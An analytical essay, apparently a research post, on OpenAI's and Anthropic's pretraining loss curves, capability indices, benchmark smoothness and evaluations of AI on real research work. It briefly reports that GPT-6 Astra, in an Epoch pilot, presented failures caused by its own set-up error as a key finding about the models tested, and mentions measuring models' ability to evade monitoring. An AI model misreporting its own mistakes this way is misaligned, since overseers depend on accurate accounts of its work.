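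*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, loss would have taken more than six years to fall from 0.90, roughly the level of OpenAI's o3 in 2025, to 0.76.

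But the earlier rate averages two very different periods. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5 and lowered the loss by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception to this lull. The ratio of seven therefore depends a good deal on how one fits the earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten.

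A plateau followed by a steep fall could also result from delayed increases in scale happening close together. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem around March 2026, with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI then scaled up several times in quick succession, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

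The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and autumn 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of METR's recent slope. AI Impacts subtracts elapsed time when it measures the size of a jump to account for situations like this. If gw is right, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. OpenAI's internal model from November has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, but one more data point isn't enough to show whether the pace is holding.

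Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If each new model lies on the old curve of loss against compute, OpenAI has simply trained bigger models, whereas a drop below that curve would mean its methods or data have improved.

### The text is also a choice

OpenAI measured loss on text held out from its own codebase. A held-out text works much like a task suite in which every token is a tiny task, weighted equally and scored by the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. This avoids the artificial jumps that come from all-or-nothing scoring, but researchers still have to choose which text to include.

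Pretraining loss weights every token equally, so it can hide a large gain in a rare skill. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a codebase depend on difficult reasoning, and that a new model raises the probability it typically assigns to the correct token there from 5% to 37%. The loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.02, which is less than a year of progress at OpenAI's old rate. A model could easily gain as much just by getting better at guessing variable names. This is one way loss can fall smoothly while performance on a single task jumps, as it did in the scaling experiments.

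The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. One of his objections is that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code would exaggerate their progress. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but grants that it could be, since OpenAI admits that it used little held-out text.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against the objection about code. He measured 19 open-weight models on nine sets of text, grouped into code, web pages and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three groups were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of group. However, the correlations between individual sets were sometimes weaker, and one company's codebase is closer to an individual set than to a broad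 mixture. He also did not test any of OpenAI's 13 models, so he cannot say whether their curve would bend as sharply on novels or legal documents.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of the model designs and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed text, because some training data resemble that text more than others, which would make the comparison unfair. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. If the same is true of large models, most progress in pretraining comes from changes in training data, which also make losses hard to compare.

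Average loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, or 900 in total. A tokenizer that splits the same passage into 950 longer tokens would give an average of about 0.95, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, an uncorrected figure would hide an improvement of about 0.045, or two years' progress at the old rate. The plateau would then be partly a result of the tokenizer change, and the bend at the end of it would be less sharp.

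Even with a perfect choice of text, equal falls in loss need not be equal gains in ability, just as equal gains on MMLU need not be. Nobody can predict text completely, so loss has a floor above zero, and its height is unknown. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3.

### Why scores can rise while loss stands still

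OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. The figure cannot register anything the later training does, however much it improves the finished product. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

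Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for loss as a measure, because it has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. The two measures rank these models in opposite order, and rescaling either measure would not change that.

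Measuring the finished model's loss instead would not help much. Suppose a held-out file contains a hard sum followed directly by its answer. A model might assign the answer a probability of 5% if it has to respond immediately, but get it right 90% of the time if it can write out some working first. The loss is calculated on the file as written, without any working, so it reflects the 5%. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

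Reinforcement learning rewards complete solutions. If a base model finds a proof in one of twenty attempts, training can raise that to fifteen, mainly by teaching the model when to check its work and which approaches to abandon. The model need not learn any new mathematics. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how perplexity and capability can diverge. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that appear in real text, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

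Ivanov also estimated how much progress occurs without a fall in pretraining loss. He fitted a linear formula to predict a reasoning model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. So about 52% of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) occurred without any fall in loss. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026, and he is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

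### A bend that the capability indices lack

Reinforcement learning explains how benchmark scores can rise without a fall in pretraining loss. OpenAI's 2026 data show the opposite puzzle: loss fell much faster, but benchmark gains did not speed up to match. According to Techkoll, METR sees no break at that time in either the ECI or METR's own capability index, the MCI, although it would have expected one if loss is related to intelligence.

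A rough calculation suggests how large the missing bend is. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI, and its loss is 0.028 lower. If that ratio held, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would correspond to a gain of about 56 points a year, almost twice the recent pace of Anthropic's models on the same index. One pair of models is weak evidence for the ratio, and GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o in other ways, but even a third of that effect should be visible.

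METR's researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation on December 5. Benchmark scores depend both on how well a model predicts each token and on how effectively it uses many output tokens, whereas loss measures only the first. If the balance between these two sources of progress changed over the years, benchmark scores could still have risen at a steady rate. For example, better prediction might have added 3 points to an index in 2025 and better use of tokens 13. If the figures were 10 and 6 in 2026, the index would rise by 16 points in both years while the loss curve bent sharply.

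This explanation requires progress in reinforcement learning to slow down just as progress in pretraining speeds up. That would be quite a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved staff and computing power from one to the other. METR calls it a possible explanation, in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. Alternatively, the indices may be too saturated or too narrow to measure what the new base models do better, or the bend may come from the codebase rather than the models.

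### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki published the data partly to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Unlike many exam benchmarks, it has not saturated.

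Anthropic's curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that it ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the last has a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. Each company uses its own text, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

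METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. Anthropic's benchmark trend steepened in late 2025, according to nostalgebraist. The two changes therefore came fairly close together, as one would expect if better pretraining contributed to the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. The November model also fits this explanation. But the bend in the loss curve is faint, and AECI scores have risen before with little change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

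Those three models illustrate Kaplan's first objection to a limit based on loss, that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage summarises his other two objections, that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Lorica adds that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress if his results for open models apply more widely, though he thinks even this might be worthwhile.

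Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data on these with OpenAI and other developers. Detecting a jump this way would again depend on a task suite, because someone has to decide which tasks represent overall capability.

### Reading the two curves together

The trends in OpenAI's benchmark scores and its pretraining loss changed almost two years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Several changes came in at about that time, and benchmarks alone can't separate their effects, but the flat loss makes better pretraining an unlikely cause of OpenAI's part in the acceleration. The acceleration is still real for people who use the models.

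A simultaneous bend in the loss and benchmark curves would be stronger evidence of a general advance than a bend in only one, because reinforcement learning cannot lower a base model's loss and changing the benchmark tasks cannot affect it. The two measures would be less independent if the held-out text was code and the benchmarks were mostly programming tasks. Even if both curves were smooth, a narrow ability that counts for little in either average could still have jumped.

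When pretraining loss bends but the capability indices do not, as happened at OpenAI in 2026, the most informative experiment would be to give base models from before and after the bend the same reinforcement learning and tools, then test them on the same tasks. If the newer models did much better, what happens after pretraining would explain why the indices did not bend. If they did no better, the next step would be to measure their loss on other kinds of text and test them on work that the indices leave out.

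## Gains on tasks that few benchmarks cover

Models could succeed early or late at the work that standard benchmarks leave out. If nobody has been improving an ability step by step, its gains may arrive in large jumps, and models may succeed at some tasks surprisingly early. But developers train models mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so models may succeed late at all other tasks.

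### Why watched benchmarks tend to be smooth

The record on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet improved along a fairly smooth curve for years, although some of the ideas behind the improvement were major. One was batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. Image models would have been much worse without it, yet the paper that introduced it in 2015 lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

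Researchers' incentives may explain such a small step. A team can publish once it beats the record and gains little from beating it by a wide margin, so it stops tuning its system and leaves the remaining gains to others. Suppose an idea adds six points to a score when fully developed. A dozen teams may each raise the record on a popular benchmark by half a point, while the first person to test the finished system on an untracked task sees all six points at once.

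The history of technology offers some support, since features that were not a product's main purpose jumped far more often than other quantities in AI Impacts' case studies. But competition does not always produce small steps. Later in 2015, a much deeper network called ResNet beat the ImageNet record by a wide margin, apparently because a large gain was easy to get.

If incentives make progress on benchmarks smooth, that smoothness is weaker evidence about AI progress in general. A defender of gradual progress can reply that the same incentives will apply on the way to very capable AI, since many teams will by then be competing for every small improvement on whatever measure matters. A sceptic can accept this and still expect a jump at the end, because competition makes people exploit known ideas thoroughly but does not ensure that they find the most powerful ones early. Smooth progress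 in the past is therefore weak evidence about the last steps before very capable AI.

The size of jumps in capability depends heavily on how mature the technology is. The first inventions that made flight possible brought larger jumps than yearly improvements to airliners do today. If developers can reach very capable AI by scaling up current systems, AI is already at the stage of smaller improvements, but if they need a few new key ideas, some of the largest jumps may still be ahead.

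A smooth curve of benchmark scores can also stop reflecting important progress. Once the best systems had passed 99% on ImageNet's easier scoring rule, which allows five guesses per picture, only tiny gains remained. A model called Florence scored 97% under the same rule without training on ImageNet's own examples, which was arguably a greater achievement than those gains but did not set a record.

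### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, debated the same question in 2021. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an AI that does something valuable extremely well, people will already be using one that does it a little worse. Yudkowsky doubts that people explore the options so thoroughly. He points to human evolution, in which brains only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's led to civilisation.

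Christiano answered the evolutionary argument in a 2018 essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could stay low for a long time and then rise quickly once selection favoured it. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on the abilities that make AI useful. Christiano thus concedes that an ability can jump enormously when nothing has been selecting for it. The dispute therefore depends on whether developers are targeting the abilities that will matter most or others that are easier to measure.

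Computer algorithms provide a rough comparison. In a related discussion, one participant guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, and for less on the problems they care about most. Another came to agree that performance improves more smoothly than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas.

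In 2022, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now favour his by about two to one, which is a modest shift. The result shows that progress on a targeted task can come sooner than a believer in gradual progress expects. But the Olympiad is one of the most closely watched tests in AI, so the result does not test the claim about untargeted tasks.

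### Why less-measured tasks may lag

Gains on tasks that few benchmarks cover may lag behind gains on benchmarked tasks because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a computer can supply millions of rewards by running a program or comparing an answer with a key. Nobody can supply rewards at that scale for choosing a research direction, because each choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Training on a measurable task also usually improves performance on that task more than on related ones.

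Benchmark builders need automatic scoring too, so benchmarks over-represent the tasks that are improving fastest. The newsletter Understanding AI makes this point about METR's suite, whose tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. Forecasts that apply the rate of improvement on benchmarks to other tasks will then be too optimistic. Suppose a model is 20 points short of the level a job requires. At a benchmark pace of 10 points a year, it would reach that level in two years, but if the skills that benchmarks leave out improve by only 4 points a year, it would take five.

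This prediction is about the average speed of progress, whereas the incentive argument is about the size of the steps, so both could be right. An ability might lag for years and then jump when a developer collects training data for it. Testing the predictions properly would require tracking the less-measured ability over time, but most of the available evidence covers only its level at one point.

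### METR's tests of judgement

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement and bear on whether AI could automate AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

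Models had still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings are consistent with the lack of useful designs if a model can clear the bar without being useful to METR. But two verbal grades are not enough to tell whether the improvement was sudden, or how it compares with a year's progress in programming. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

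The task with philosophical arguments resembles Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR (2026) used it in September to evaluate Opus 5.5, along with a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 560 texts that each take a position, 1,461 arguments against them, and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. A model also rates the arguments, rather than deciding which side of a philosophical dispute is right, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'.

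*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early version of the dataset, lists seven criteria for rating arguments, including an argument's strength, its clarity and how central its target is to the position. Emery Cooper rated the vast majority of the arguments, and three other people each rated more than a hundred as a check. The full dataset averages fewer than one and a half ratings per argument, so more than half the arguments must have only one. The answers treated as correct therefore largely reflect one careful person's judgement.

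Scoring by correlation complicates the comparison between models and human experts. A correlation ignores the overall level of the ratings, so a model that rated every argument 20 points too high could still get a perfect score. Random variation in the experts' ratings also lowers the correlation between them. If two equally reliable experts' ratings correlate at 0.70, a model that perfectly captured their shared judgement would correlate with either of them at about 0.84. A model could therefore agree with an expert better than a second expert does because it is more consistent. If METR compared humans and models in this way, the models fell short despite that advantage, which makes the result stronger evidence of a lag.

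METR (2026) made the same distinction when it evaluated a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of the model's results in the training contest and information from Anthropic. This leaves open whether the model's judgement improved by as much.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Some of the most direct evidence about real work comes from AI developers' own staff. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that OpenAI now had an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

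OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives figures on how often such work succeeds. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The two announcements give very different impressions of the same company's progress, but they do not contradict each other, since a system can complete some tasks lasting several days while failing more than half of those lasting a few hours.

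Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests. The inference tasks may be harder partly because the code is large and an agent needs to know a lot about it. Whether a computer can check the work does not explain the gap alone, because inference code can be tested automatically for speed and correct output.

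Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) similarly found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It found that AI was automating some components of the work but people remained involved.

### A gap of 33 times

Ramez Naam, the technology writer who had disputed Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with benchmark trends. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that influential charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work and that the gap is growing.

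Naam estimates that the best models had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which he gives as 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are smaller because they compare each company's data with the estimated horizon of the matching model, not the best model available. If the internal figures are the same in both comparisons, the matching models' estimated horizons are between six and seven hours.

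Naam estimated those longer horizons, which METR did not measure, by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons. That conversion may not hold for the newest models. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a further factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Measuring horizons at 80% success also widens the gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. If this estimate and the 12-minute 80% horizon describe the same models, the 50% horizon is about 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with about five times on METR's tasks. Naam's ratio of 33 would then fall to about 15 at 50% success.

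Some real requests may also be impossible to complete as written, because the instructions are incomplete or a necessary file is missing. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, the horizon for 94% success is a fifth of the horizon for 80%, so the impossible requests could make the internal 80% horizon look five times too short. They would reduce the measured 50% horizon by only about a third.

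The two sets of human times may also describe different kinds of people. In METR's test, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to repair software as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to researchers who know the project, while METR's refer to skilled outsiders, one hour on OpenAI's scale might correspond to many hours on METR's. A factor of five from this difference and another factor of five from impossible requests would together account for a factor of 25 in the 33-fold gap. Nobody has measured either correction for OpenAI's data, so this shows only that ordinary differences in definition could produce most of the gap.

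Even if the ratio of 33 were correct, it would not mean that one set of tasks is 33 times as hard as the other. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks on METR's suite. If the same were true of OpenAI's tasks, going from 12 to 30 minutes would multiply the horizon by 2.5 but require almost no gain in ability.

Naam has a stronger case about what people can delegate today. A manager who wants to know which requests an agent can handle unsupervised should look at results on real requests, including impossible ones. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This comparison of growth rates would be stronger evidence than his ratios, because a constant difference in definitions cancels out when he compares a company's data over time.

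The tasks were probably changing as well. OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work. If researchers respond to a better model by giving it harder two-hour tasks, the success rate on two-hour tasks can stay flat even though the model has improved. METR's suite avoids this problem because its tasks don't change. OpenAI could separate changes in the model from changes in the tasks by saving a sample of requests from June and giving them to each new model.

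### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and people graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

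The models may have met the easier requirements first, so the score does not mean that they were 65% of the way to doing the job. They did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models rather than as a mistake in the set-up.

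Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

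These results partly support both predictions. The leading models fall short on open-ended work, as one would expect if training favours checkable tasks. But Anthropic's score rose from 65% to 82% between two successive models, a large gain that is barely visible in their index scores. Anthropic's known strength in office work, a pattern Epoch calls Claudiness, may explain part of the gain. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the trials used few tasks and were graded by hand, and the tasks may have differed somewhat between October and November.

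Some work is useful to an employer only if it meets every requirement. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, its work will be acceptable about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, the work will be acceptable about 14% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. The handover of a task to AI could therefore look sudden in employment data even if quality improves steadily.

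Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what models still cannot do, but it biases the record towards showing a lag. A model that scored 100% on the removed task and averaged 65% on nine others would average 68.5% on all ten, but only 65% after the removal. If evaluators keep removing tasks as models master them, the tasks that represent "real work" will increasingly be those that AI does badly.

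### Success before the benchmark

Early generalisation is hard to find in standard suites because, according to METR, developers mostly make tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years. An ability that everyone expects to take ten years will therefore rarely have a test if it arrives early. The suites also leave out abilities in which models are far behind, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, for which METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two minutes.

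In the summer of 2020, users found that GPT-3 could turn plain English descriptions into code for simple web pages. No standard benchmark covered this skill, and it surprised many people. A year later, OpenAI researchers introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic checks, and GPT-3 solved none of them. The earlier demonstrations were real, but people had chosen the requests and shared the ones that worked. Whether GPT-3 could already program in 2020 depends on whether occasional success is enough or the skill must be reliable.

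A model can also be the first to do something without being ahead of trend. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR still found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, because steady progress regularly brings new tasks within reach. On a separate open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

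Calculating how early a success came requires a trend from earlier models, and tasks that few benchmarks cover usually don't have one. People tend to build a test after a striking success has drawn attention to the ability, so they have one impressive result and no comparable scores from previous models. Exploit development may be a real case of an early gain, but its most informative test suites also arrived late.

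Selective reporting makes the missing baseline more misleading. Suppose people care about 200 tasks that few benchmarks cover, and models master each one on average when the benchmark trend predicts, with a typical error of six months either way. By chance alone, the success furthest ahead of its predicted date will come about 16 months early. If only that success becomes news, AI will seem to generalise far ahead of trend. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it presented GPT-5's contributions to science, describing its examples as curated illustrations and not a systematic sample.

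To show that a model succeeded at a task earlier than expected, researchers would need a task and scoring rule fixed in advance, results from several earlier models tested under the same conditions, and a dated forecast of when models would succeed. They would also need to list the other tasks they tried, including those on which success came later than expected. Written ratings of the abilities a task demands could supply the forecast, if the success rates they predict prove accurate. Researchers can fill in some of the missing results later by testing earlier models that are still available, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, but the forecast must be made in advance.

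A few records date from before AI became useful in their field. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected long-running records for seven problems, including image classification, data compression, computer chess and matrix multiplication. AI had contributed to two of the records, but none showed a clear change of slope, although METR did see clear changes in the discovery of software flaws and mathematical results. In January, another group had reported improving the best known result on all five problems it attempted. Such a list of successes can suggest an acceleration that a record begun before AI became useful does not show.

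One of those seven records, the matrix-multiplication exponent, then jumped. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians had lowered it only from 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which outside researchers have since re-proved. In November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. At the average rate since 1990, the improvement would have taken about a thousand years. Measured from 1969, when Volker Strassen's method gave an exponent of 2.81, it is only about 13 years ahead of trend, but that is still a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

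This case does not fit the incentive argument well, since mathematicians had been trying to beat this record for more than half a century. A defender of the argument could answer that few people worked on it, and with little money. However, the jump in the record may not reflect a jump in the AI's ability, because a proof is either complete or not, and steady improvement can produce nothing for years and then the whole result. To find out how far the model was ahead of its predecessors, researchers would have to give those earlier models the same problem and computing budget and see how much of the proof they could find.
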